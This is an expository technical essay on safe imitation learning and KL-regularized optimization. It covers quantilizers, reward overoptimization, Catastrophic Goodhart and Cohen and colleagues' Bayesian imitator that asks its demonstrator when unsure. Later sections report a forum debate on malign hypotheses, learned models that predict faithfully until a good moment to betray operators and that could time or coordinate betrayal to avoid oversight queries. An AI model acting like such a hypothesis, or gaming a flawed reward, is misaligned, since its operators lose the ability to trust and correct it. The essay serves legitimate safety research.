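Here $x$ is a whole text, $P$ is the base policy's distribution over texts, $Q$ is the new one, and $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. To find the best $Q$, add a term $\lambda(1-\sum_x Q(x))$ that makes the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $Q(x)$ to zero:

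$$r(x)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}+1\Big)-\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $Q(x)$ gives

$$Q^*(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the only maximum, because the objective is strictly concave. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the same derivation. It requires that the reward have an upper limit, so that $Z$ is finite, and that $Q$ assign probability only to texts that have some probability under $P$.

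Each extra $\beta$ of reward multiplies a text's odds by $e$, about 2.7. If the employee offers a phone call half the time and making the offer gets $\beta$ more reward than not making it, the optimizer offers one 73% of the time. A text with probability $10^{-9}$ needs $20.7\beta$ more reward than every other text to reach 50%. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no text becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable. With $R=4.6\beta$ that factor is about 100, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $f=0.01$.

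This cap holds for texts that the program writes alone. When clients answer between its replies, the program can reweight only its own replies. The formula then applies to each reply separately, with $r$ replaced by a measure of what that reply leads to, and the cap on whole trajectories no longer follows.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence that a text is good, and $Q^*$ is the posterior. In this reading, a flawed reward is misleading evidence, and $\beta$ determines how much weight it gets. A quantilizer fits the same pattern if the evidence is that the action belongs to the best hundredth.

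The reading also explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy always produces the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it makes plain reward maximization the wrong description of what developers want from a language model.

### What a KL budget buys

Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. The best policy for a given target has the same exponential form, with $\beta$ at whatever value makes the divergence equal the target. A fixed $\beta$ limits how much a given reward can change a text's odds, but a fixed target does not, because $\beta$ keeps falling until the divergence reaches the target.

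Suppose the leak earns the highest reward and the employee's own chance of leaking is $10^{-9}$. The table compares the leak chance that a KL budget allows with the leak chance of a quantilizer whose KL from the employee, $\log(1/f)$, equals that budget.

| Total KL | Fraction $f$ of the quantilizer | Leak chance, KL budget | Leak chance, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.37 | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
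| 4.6 nats | 0.01 | 25% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 nats | 1 in 22,026 | 52% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 20.7 nats | 1 in a billion | 100% | 100% |

The difference arises because KL is an average over the optimizer's own behavior. With a limit of 10 nats, the optimizer can leak the list in about half of all years, using 20 nats in each, and behave like the employee in the others. A quantilizer can't concentrate its divergence like this, because every trajectory it keeps has the same likelihood ratio.

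The leak doesn't have to earn much more than the next-best option. Suppose that in January the program chooses what to do for the year. An ordinary year earns 0, a discount campaign that the employee would run in one year out of ten thousand earns 0.9, and a leak earns 1. Running the campaign with certainty gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the imitator. An optimizer limited to 10 nats uses the remaining 0.8 to pursue the last 0.1 of reward, which raises the chance of a leak to nearly 10%. With a fixed penalty of $\beta=0.1$ per nat, the chance would be about one in 80,000.

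Cohen and colleagues also point out that a policy that imitates the base policy for a while keeps its whole budget for later. For example, an assistant could answer mail exactly as the employee would until December and then use all 10 nats on one message, so eleven months of faultless behavior are no evidence that the budget is small enough.

The problem is worse when the constraint is on total variation. By the theorem mentioned earlier, only reward-maximizing actions then gain probability, whereas the exponential formula raises the probability of all texts with above-average reward. To prove the theorem, suppose the optimizer takes some action more often than the employee does, and a better action is available. We can move a small amount of probability from a trajectory that starts with the first action to one that starts with the better action and continues optimally. Removing that probability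 reduces the total variation by the same amount, and adding it elsewhere increases the total variation by at most that much. The new policy therefore still satisfies the constraint and earns more, so the original was not optimal. The proof holds however good the imitator is.

### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied flawed rewards experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They took one reward as the real one and built a simpler proxy that nearly agreed with it on the base policy's behavior. Then they optimized the proxy and measured how far the optimization had gone by the KL divergence from the base policy. As the divergence grew, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola.

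Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when limiting the KL prevents this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. Whether the limit works depends on how fast the probability of a large error shrinks as the error grows. The distribution of $X$ is heavy-tailed if, for every $t>0$, $\Pr(X>x)$ exceeds $e^{-tx}$ once $x$ is large enough, so extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare.

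If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the employee's chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x > 1$, so she gets a reward above 1,000 once in a billion times. Raising that chance to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergences would allow gains of at most 0.55 and 0.024.

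For language models, the proof assumes that the model writes the whole text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true utility $V$ is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy has almost the same average utility. The proxy reward can thus grow without limit while the true utility barely changes.

The assumption about $V$ is doubtful for catastrophes. If the damage the employee might do is heavy-tailed, the same construction applies to damage, and some policies within a tiny KL divergence of hers can have arbitrarily large expected damage. An optimizer would choose one only if the reward favored it. A quantilizer with $f=0.01$ can't choose one, because its expected damage is at most 100 times hers.

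The result fails when the error is light-tailed and independent of the utility. In the exponential formula, $e^{(X+V)/\beta}$ then splits into a factor for the error and a factor for the utility, so the optimizer reweights $V$ exactly as it would if the reward were perfect. As $\beta$ falls toward zero, the average utility rises without limit, provided $V$ has no upper limit. For example, suppose both are normal and the error has four times the variance of the utility. A budget of 10 nats then raises the proxy by 10 and the true utility by 2, in units of the utility's standard deviation. Most of the gain is error, but the optimization still helps. (Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for every light-tailed error, but an error whose tail falls only as fast as $e^{-x}$ makes $Z$ infinite once $\beta$ drops below 1.)

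The guarantee requires the error to be independent of the utility. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the error averages zero for every value of the utility but varies only where the utility is between −1 and 1. The highest-scoring outcomes all come from that range, so selecting harder on the proxy eventually stops improving the utility. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but by the normal formula it should be 1, because the top scores concentrate near the upper edge of the range. The gains stop in either case.

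They also prove both results for a quantilizer that selects at random among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, where $f$ is the base policy's chance of exceeding that threshold. If the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility falls back to the employee's own as $f$ shrinks. This happens because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error, which carries no information about the utility. The $1/f$ limit on catastrophes also loosens as $f$ shrinks, so beyond some point a smaller $f$ adds risk without any benefit.

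To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues used them to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case with random sequences. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high reward. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the reward by only about 0.026. They could not search all possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

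Even when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, an optimizer with a fixed KL penalty may not end up with a useless policy, because other policies also score well. Kwa and colleagues think a useless policy is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a target value. Once the proxy reward is very large, the optimizer then gains more by giving up quality than by exploiting errors less often. Bounding the reward by clipping it would rule out the problem, but a stock-trading program with clipped rewards would get the same reward for every loss past the clipping threshold, however large.

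Light tails don't explain why the real reward fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, since it should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on the utility, because text that exploits a reward model's mistakes tends to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. Cohen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the base policy in such experiments is only a learned approximation of people.

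## 2020 to 2022: a Bayesian imitator that asks the demonstrator when unsure

A quantilizer or a KL budget is only as safe as the imitator it is built on, and most guarantees for imitators assume that the learner can start over after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues set out to remove this assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, first circulated in 2021 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. Their imitator cannot start over and has no separate training phase, so every reply it sends goes to a real client. When it is unsure what the employee would write, it lets her write the reply.

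The paper also drops two other common assumptions. Many earlier proofs assume that the world's states can recur, so the learner can see what the demonstrator does in the same state again. Cohen and colleagues let the clients and the employee respond to the entire history, which never repeats. Earlier bounds were also strongest for a predictable demonstrator, because the learner can then discard a candidate model after one wrong prediction. If the employee chooses at random, a single reply refutes only the models that gave it probability zero, and the learner has to weigh the evidence for the others.

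Realizability remains. The employee's exact policy must be on a list of candidates, finite or countably infinite, that the learner holds from the start.

### The pessimistic agent of 2020

The method grew out of a reward-seeking agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, to avoid disasters nobody has described to it. The agent holds a list of world-models, each a hypothesis about how the world responds to actions and what reward follows, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward among those models.

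An agent this pessimistic avoids trying anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, a person or trusted program that chooses an action in its place. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and computes the reward the mentor would get. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of deferring goes to zero.

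Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Let $B$ be such an event, let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_B$ be a world that is identical except that every reward after $B$ is zero. Until $B$ happens, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them, and $\mu_B$ keeps a fixed multiple $c_B$ of the true model's probability. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the worst-case set always contains $\mu_B$, and any plan that leads straight to $B$ is worth nothing. The agent then picks something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes $B$ for the first time by its own action is at most

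$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_B\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent gave the true model at the start.

The agent does not need to be told what $B$ is, but its list of models must contain $\mu_B$. This holds if the list includes every model up to some level of computational complexity and recognizing $B$ is easy enough. The theorem applies equally to the first leak of the client list and the first reply in Portuguese.

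Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1. In their counterexample, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, earning a reward of 1 for heads and one half for tails. For every $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so an observer who counts for long enough can tell the two apart. This is good for an agent meant to earn reward, but an imitator has to produce heads half the time.

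### How the imitator chooses a reply

The 2021 imitator applies the same caution to models of the demonstrator and has no reward. Each candidate model on its list is a complete policy. At step $t$, the imitator does the following:

1. It weights each candidate $\pi$ by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action:
$$w_t(\pi)\;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t,\ \text{asked at }k}\pi(a_k\mid h_k).$$
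The imitator's own replies don't count, since they are no evidence about her.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and forms the top set. A candidate belongs to it if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it.
3. For each action $a$, it finds the smallest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to $a$. Call this $m_t(a)$.
4. It takes action $a$ with probability $m_t(a)$. The minima usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, $\theta_t=1-\sum_a m_t(a)$, it asks the demonstrator, who then chooses the action herself.

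The parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the top set has at most $1/\alpha$ members. A smaller $\alpha$ admits less probable candidates, which lowers the minima and makes the imitator ask more often.

In this example of a single step, the assistant has three candidates and can either offer the client a phone call or not.

| Candidate | Weight | Weight divided by combined weight so far | Offers a call | Offers none |
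|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With $\alpha=0.1$, the top set contains models 1 and 2. Across these two models, the smallest probability of a call is 0.5 and the smallest probability of no call is 0.4. So the assistant offers a call 50% of the time, offers none 40% of the time, and asks the employee the remaining 10%. If model 1 is true, the employee offers a call in half of the cases where she is asked, so 55% of clients get an offer.

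With $\alpha=0.02$, model 3 joins the top set. The minima are now 0.5 and 0.1, so the assistant asks 40% of the time. If it asks and she doesn't offer a call, Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rescales them to 0.77, 0.22 and 0.011. Model 3 then drops out of the top set, and the assistant asks only 10% of the time at the next step like this one. If she had offered a call, model 3's weight would have risen to 0.083 and it would have stayed in the set.

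Asking more often doesn't by itself bring the mix of replies closer to hers. At $\alpha=0.02$, before any update, 70% of clients are offered a call, compared with 55% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 50% if she wrote every reply. When the assistant decides alone, it mostly offers calls, because model 3 lowers the probability of the other option to 0.1. When it asks her, she answers in her usual proportions, which doesn't make up for the other replies the assistant sends too rarely. Uncertainty can therefore make an action more common than it would be if she acted alone, and the last two theorems depend on the size of that increase.

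The minimum works best on actions the demonstrator would never take, because an action is ruled out if any candidate in the top set gives it probability zero. Suppose the true model has half the weight. The other half belongs to a candidate that agrees with her exactly until one morning in March, when it gives a 99% chance to leaking the client list. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages the two and leaks the list with probability 0.495, although its forward KL from her is only 0.68 nats. The imitator gives the leak probability zero. It writes an ordinary reply 1% of the time and otherwise asks her, and her answer cuts the other candidate's weight from 0.5 to about 0.01.

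Alignment researchers worry that machine learning might produce such candidates. Their term is "mesa-optimizer", a learned model that pursues goals of its own, possibly predicting well only until a good moment to act. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the paper, presents the method as a way to bound what mesa-optimizers could accomplish. The remedy it gives is to "ask for help when plausible stochastic models disagree about probabilities." (Commenters disputed how many questions this would take, and the next section covers their objections.)

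### Why the questions become rare

Let $w_D$ be the true policy's weight at the start, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions, and

$$s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w_D}+12\Big).$$

Theorem 1 limits the chance of asking, summed over the imitator's whole unending life:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\;\le\;s.$$

An infinite sum of cubes can be finite only if $\theta_t$ goes to zero. It also follows that the expected number of steps at which the chance of asking is 10% or more is at most $1000s$. Over the first $H$ steps, the expected number of questions is at most $s^{1/3}H^{2/3}$, because the cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes. If the horizon becomes eight times as long, this limit on the questions becomes four times as large and the limit on their share of all steps halves. (The informal proof idea for Theorem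 5 gives the growth as the square of the number of steps, but the paper's own inequalities give the two-thirds power.)

The proof starts with an easier problem, in which a predictor sees every action the demonstrator takes. It predicts with a mixture of the few highest-weighted candidates, each in proportion to its weight. The true policy starts with weight $w_D$, and if the mixture kept making errors, the other candidates would lose weight to the true policy. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected sum of the mixture's squared errors over all time is at most $6/w_D+3$, however many candidates it contains.

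If the mixtures are accurate, their members must be accurate too. In the table, the mixture of models 1 and 2 gives a call the probability $(0.70\times0.5+0.25\times0.6)/0.95$. Solving for model 2 shows that its prediction equals 3.8 times the mixture's minus 2.8 times model 1's. If the mixture and model 1 are both close to the truth, model 2 must be close as well, though the errors can grow by a factor of up to 3.8. That factor is 1 divided by model 2's entry in the third column, and for members of the top set it never exceeds $1/\alpha$. Squaring this bound gives $1/\alpha^2$, and summing over at most $1/\alpha$ members gives the $1/\alpha^3$ in the formula.

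So the squared gaps between the true probabilities and the minima have a finite expected sum. The chance of asking, $\theta_t$, is the sum of these gaps over all actions, and its square is at most $|\mathcal A|$ times the sum of their squares. If the imitator saw the demonstrator's choice at every step, the expected sum of $\theta_t^2$ would therefore be at most $s$. But it sees her choice only when it asks, which happens with probability $\theta_t$. Each step then contributes $\theta_t\times\theta_t^2$ to the expected sum, so the bound applies to the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ instead.

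### Keeping the true policy in the top set

The veto protects the clients only while the true policy is in the top set. Let $E$ be the event that it never leaves. According to Theorem 2,

$$Q(E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w_D}.$$

The proof tracks the quantity $1/w_t(\pi^D)$, which gets large when the evidence makes the true policy look improbable. In the table, with model 1 as the truth, it is $1/0.70$, or about 1.43. If the assistant asks, the quantity rises to 1.56 when the employee offers a call and falls to 1.30 when she doesn't. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 1.43. In general the quantity never rises on average, so it behaves like the fortune of a gambler whose bets are at best fair. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a one in $c$ chance of ever multiplying his money by $c$. The quantity starts at $1/w_D$, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$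 is at most $\alpha/w_D$. While it stays below $1/\alpha$, the true policy is in the top set.

The bound in this theorem does not depend on time. With a thousand equally weighted candidates and $\alpha$ at one in a million, the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most one in a thousand, even if the assistant answers mail forever. Cohen and colleagues note that developers can raise $w_D$ by letting the demonstrator act alone for a while and using the resulting weights as the starting ones. For the mail assistant, the employee's archive would supply these demonstrations.

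While the true policy is in the top set, no minimum can exceed the true probability. The minima therefore fall short of her probabilities by exactly $\theta_t$ in total:

$$\sum_a\big|m_t(a)-\pi^D(a\mid h_t)\big|=\theta_t.$$

Combined with Theorem 1, this gives Theorem 3, which states that the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_a\big|m_t(a)-\pi^D(a\mid h_t)\big|\Big)^{3}\,\Big|\,E\Big]\;\le\;\frac{s}{1-\alpha/w_D}.$$

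This imitator computes $\theta_t$ before every reply, so as long as $E$ holds, a developer can use the equality to find the exact gap without knowing the demonstrator's policy. Log loss on an archive doesn't allow this.

### Clients and an employee who ignore the record

The remaining theorems compare whole courses of events and assume fairness, meaning that neither the employee's choices nor the clients' responses depend on the record of who chose which reply.

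When the assistant asks, the employee must answer as she would if she had written all the earlier mail herself. If she remembers only the exchanges she handled, her answer depends on which ones those were, as it does for the human in Yudkowsky's example who never saw the 99 simulated questions. She would have to read the whole correspondence before answering and stand by whatever the assistant had already told the client. She must also not change her habits because a program now does most of the work.

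### At most $1+\theta$ times as likely

Theorems 4 and 5 depend on one inequality. An action can happen because the imitator takes it or because the demonstrator takes it when asked. While the true policy is in the top set, the probability of the first is at most hers, and the probability of the second is $\theta_t$ times hers. So

$$\pi^I(a\mid h_t)=m_t(a)+\theta_t\,\pi^D(a\mid h_t)\;\le\;(1+\theta_t)\,\pi^D(a\mid h_t).$$

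In the example with $\alpha=0.02$, a call has probability 0.7 for the imitator and 0.5 for the demonstrator, a ratio of exactly 1.4. The inequality caps the likelihood ratio, and a cap of this kind is the strongest guarantee in the earlier comparison of divergences. The cap gets closer to 1 as the imitator asks less often, and an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

The reverse KL at a single step is then at most $\log(1+\theta_t)$, which is less than $\theta_t$. Adding up over $H$ steps and using the limit on the expected number of questions gives Theorem 4. With $P_E$ and $Q_E$ for the two trajectory distributions given that $E$ holds,

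$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_E\parallel P_E)\;\le\;\frac{s^{1/3}H^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w_D)^2}-\log\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{w_D}\Big).$$

This bounds the reverse KL without requiring an estimate of how often she would leak the list. The average per step shrinks as the horizon grows, but the total keeps growing. For any $\alpha$, the right-hand side exceeds 20.7 nats from the first reply, and at that size such a bound no longer limits how often the imitator leaks the list, even if she would leak it only one time in a billion.

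Theorem 5 limits the probability of a bad event directly. Suppose developers knew that the query probabilities could never add up to more than 5 in a year. The product of the factors $1+\theta_t$ would then be at most $e^5$, or about 148, and the assistant could raise the probability of a leak from one in a billion to at most about one in 6.7 million. But Theorem 1 limits the questions only on average, and the years that contain a leak may be far from average. Perhaps a leak can happen only when clients write in ways the employee has hardly ever faced. The candidates would then disagree all year, and the product would be largest in the years when a leak is possible.

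Cohen and colleagues allow for the worst case. Let $p$ be the probability of the bad event $B$ under the demonstrator, and let $q$ be the probability under the imitator that $B$ happens and the true policy stays in the top set throughout. If the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ is at most $s$ over all courses of events, it is at most $s/q$ over those that make up $q$, since the others contribute at least zero. The same steps as before limit the expected sum of the query probabilities in those cases to $(H^2s/q)^{1/3}$, and the product of the factors then gives

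$$\log\frac qp\;\le\;\Big(\frac{H^2s}{q}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The published theorem solves this for $q$:

$$q\;\le\;\frac{H^2s}{\Big(\log\frac{H^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\big(1+\tfrac13(H^2s/p)^{1/3}\big)\Big)^{3}}.$$

As $p$ approaches zero, the limit on $q$ shrinks roughly as $H^2s/(\log(1/p))^3$, while a limit based on reverse KL shrinks only as $1/\log(1/p)$. If we ignore the small corrections for $E$ in Theorem 4, the new limit is about the cube of Theorem 4's limit for a sufficiently rare event. Where reverse KL allows a 10% chance of the event, Theorem 5 allows about 0.1%.

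This result differs in kind from the guarantees of 2010 to 2015, which did not improve for the imitator even if the employee was a billion times more careful. It involves no loss function, so it holds however bad the event is. But the limit is below 1 only if $p$ is smaller than $e^{-(H^2s)^{1/3}}$, which for a year of mail is lower than the probability of any real event. The announcement post says the bounds could probably be much tighter.

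The true policy may also drop out of the top set. Including that chance, the imitator's full probability of $B$ is at most $q+\alpha/w_D$. To keep the second term below one in a billion, $\alpha$ has to be below a billionth of $w_D$, but every tenfold cut in $\alpha$ makes $s$ a thousand times larger. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the second term overstates the danger, because it would be strange for most bad events to be correlated with whether the true policy stays in the top set. If $B$ is independent of whether the true policy stays in the top set, the full probability of $B$ is $q/Q(E)$, which is barely more than $q$.

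### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the algorithm in a toy experiment set at a travel agency. The imitator had about half a million candidate models of the demonstrator, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with different random seeds, the agency never lost a client, and the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of 486.75 times per run (plus or minus 52.63), or about once in 67 steps.

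With $\alpha$ this small, the imitator is slow to drop a candidate. If all candidates start with equal weight, one leaves the top set only after the evidence against it reaches about 32 nats. Removing a candidate that gives half the true probability to each of the demonstrator's replies would take about 47 questions. By Theorem 2, the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set would be at most one in 200 million.

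Twenty runs without a lost client are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of losing a client of up to 14% per run. The theorems don't give a tighter limit, because the query probabilities in a run add up to about 487 on average, and a run with that total gives a product of the factors $1+\theta_t$ of at least $2^{487}$, or about $10^{146}$. The experiment does show that the number of questions can be modest, whereas Theorem 1 alone would have allowed the imitator to ask at every step.

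## 2021 to 2026: objections to the Bayesian imitator, and later learners that ask or stop

Theorem 5 limits the imitator's chance of a catastrophe, $q$, only if the demonstrator's chance, $p$, is lower than the probability of any real event. Numbers show how much lower. Suppose the assistant has two possible actions and works for 1,000 steps, the true policy starts with 1% of the weight, and $\alpha=0.001$. Then

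$$s=\frac{2}{0.001^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{0.01}+12\Big)\approx4.8\times10^{12},\qquad (H^2s)^{1/3}\approx1.69\times10^{6}.$$

The theorem gives a limit below 1 only if $p$ is smaller than about $e^{-1{,}690{,}000}$, which has about 734,000 zeros after the decimal point. Other settings change this threshold but not the conclusion.

| Starting weight of the true policy | $\alpha$ | Chance that it ever leaves the top set, at most | Theorem 5 is informative only for $p$ below |
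|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10% | $e^{-1.69\text{ million}}$ |
| 0.01 | $10^{-8}$ | one in a million | $e^{-169\text{ billion}}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | $e^{-9{,}865}$ |

A cruder argument gives a tighter bound than Theorem 5 for horizons under about 14 trillion steps. The chance of asking never exceeds 1, so while the true policy is in the top set, no action is more than twice as probable under the imitator as under the demonstrator. Over 1,000 steps that gives $q\le2^{1000}p$, or about $e^{693}p$, which is useless for a one-in-a-billion leak. Over ten replies, it limits a one-in-a-billion event to a probability of about one in a million.

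Developers could also enforce a limit themselves by having the imitator keep a running product of the factors $1+\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is its chance of asking, and leave everything to the employee once the next factor would take the product past 100. Then $q$ can't exceed $100p$ while the true policy is in the top set. But seven steps with $\theta_t$ close to 1 would take the product past 100, so the imitator would need a lot of training on the employee's replies before it started.

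The only part of Theorem 5 that still holds is its claim that, for a fixed horizon and a fixed list of candidates, $q$ goes to zero as $p$ does.

Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that $s$ grows like $1/w_D^4$, because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than the true policy's starting weight $w_D$. Halving $w_D$ therefore makes $s$ sixteen times larger. Error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only with $\log(1/w_D)$, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible. Training on the employee's archive first would usually raise $w_D$ quickly, but it would barely help if each wrong candidate disagreed with her at only one step, with a different step for each.

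### Malign hypotheses

That case was the main subject of a long debate under the announcement post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that a training process may select a mesa-optimizer, a model with goals of its own. Participants called such a model a malign hypothesis when it was one of a Bayesian learner's candidates. The model that leaked the client list one morning in March was an example.

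Such a candidate could be on the list without anyone deliberately putting it there. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the list could contain every program that computes a policy, with shorter programs getting more weight, and some short programs might simulate worlds with intelligent beings in them. In the thread, Rohin Shah described a simulated alien civilization that works out its situation, predicts well in order to be selected, and eventually turns on the people who rely on it. The participants therefore discussed malign hypotheses as strategic players.

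### How many questions

Paul Christiano considered a case with $N$ equally weighted candidates, one of which is right, and $N$ decisions. At one decision, all the wrong candidates predict the same disastrous action and only the true one disagrees. At each of the others, a different wrong candidate disagrees with the safe action that the rest predict. One candidate disagrees with all the others at every decision, so the learner has to ask every time. The number of questions is then $1/w_D$, where $w_D$ is the prior weight of the true candidate. Christiano thought that for a model of a real person $w_D$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

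Cohen agreed with the conclusion and added that his own bound was worse, but he found the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. He argued that most candidates that start with more weight than the truth would mispredict the first ordinary message, and that as long as each answer eliminates half of them, the number of questions grows only with $\log(1/w_D)$. For Christiano's figure, that logarithm is about $10^{14}$, so the method is practical only if a single answer eliminates far more than half of the remaining candidates, which a long written reply might do. Christiano replied that if the method relies on a phase of rapid elimination, the theorem should cover it. Cohen agreed, though he thought it might be hard to formalize.

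Eventually the only candidates left with much weight would be those that can predict the employee perfectly but sometimes don't. From then on, the number of questions depends on how much weight the malign candidates have compared with the true one. Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on similar learners, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise. It assumes two possible actions and deterministic candidates. At the start, the malign candidates have a total weight of at most $M$, and the true one has a weight of at least $w$.

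1. Add up the starting weights of the surviving candidates that predict each action.
2. If one action leads by more than $M$, or has no opposition, take it. The malign candidates can't have produced a lead that large.
3. Otherwise ask, and discard every candidate that was wrong.

While the surviving weight is much larger than $M$, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one candidate of weight $w$ or more. The total number of questions is therefore roughly $\log(1/M)+M/w$, or about 17 when $M=0.01$ and $w=0.001$.

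This algorithm drops the veto, so candidates that are mistaken but not malign can outvote the true one. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without malign candidates is safe. That is a large assumption for a rare catastrophe, because a candidate that isn't malign can still fail to account for a certain attachment containing the client list.

Christiano accepted that the sketch settles the number of questions for a predictable human. He expected about $(M/w)^2$ questions for a human who acts at random, where a malign candidate can shift the probabilities slightly. He also thought there was a significant chance that $M/w$ is $2^{100}$ or more. He argued that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the honest model needed a hundred more bits than an effective malign one. An assistant that needed $2^{100}$ answers would have to ask the employee about every message for longer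 than the universe has existed.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter than the malign one. A malign model has to work out what the employee would do and also decide when to betray her, so the honest part alone should take fewer bits. Christiano objected that a part of a program can be longer than the whole. For example, a short program might derive a long description of a human and then run it. He added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need the algorithm, because using the shortest model that fits would be safe. Cohen replied that he thought this was the most likely case, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong. The ratio $M/w$ is therefore unknown, and so is the number of questions a real employee would face.

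### Can malign hypotheses choose their moment?

The worst case requires each malign candidate to pick a different step. Cohen doubted that they would, because some moments are better for betrayal than others, and if many candidates choose the same one, a single answer refutes them all. Spreading out would wear down the employee, but only the candidates still waiting would benefit, so no individual candidate has a reason to do it.

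Christiano answered that a moment many malign candidates choose is a bad time to betray the operators, since the imitator will almost certainly ask a question then. A competent candidate does better at any other good moment with a lower chance of a question. He argued that if the operators will answer only a billion questions and there are a billion competent malign candidates, the operators should expect to lose at least as much as they would from a betrayal at the billionth-best opportunity.

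Cohen replied that the candidates' predictions are fixed before the imitator decides whether to ask. The imitator asks when those predictions differ, so a candidate's attempt at betrayal prompts a question to the employee, which prevents it. He also cared about the long-run share of steps on which the imitator asks, rather than the total number of questions. His reply holds as long as the employee keeps answering. Christiano's argument applies once she stops, and a company that deploys an assistant to save her time will want her to stop at some point.

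Evan Hubinger raised a different kind of coordination. The malign candidates could all imitate the demonstrator perfectly until the imitator no longer consulted the true policy, then all act against the demonstrator at once. Cohen answered that the true policy doesn't drop out if $\alpha$ is small enough. In the same thread, Koen Holtman gave an example in which $\alpha$ is too large. With ten billion equally weighted candidates and $\alpha=1/10{,}000$, the top set holds at most 10,000 of them, probably without the true one. If those in the set agree on a disastrous action, the imitator takes it without asking. With $\alpha$ below one in ten billion, the top set includes every candidate, and the true one's disagreement is enough to stop the imitator from taking the action on its own. Developers therefore need a good estimate of $w_D$, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general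 guidance on how to get one.

Christiano also asked how many questions it would take to keep the chance of catastrophe from exceeding the demonstrator's by more than a small fraction, say 1%. He thought the number must be at least of order one divided by that fraction, or 100 in this case. Cohen doubted that one could do better, but had no proof that his method needs so few. He also confirmed that no amount of data brings his KL bound to zero.

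### Does it solve the problem in its title?

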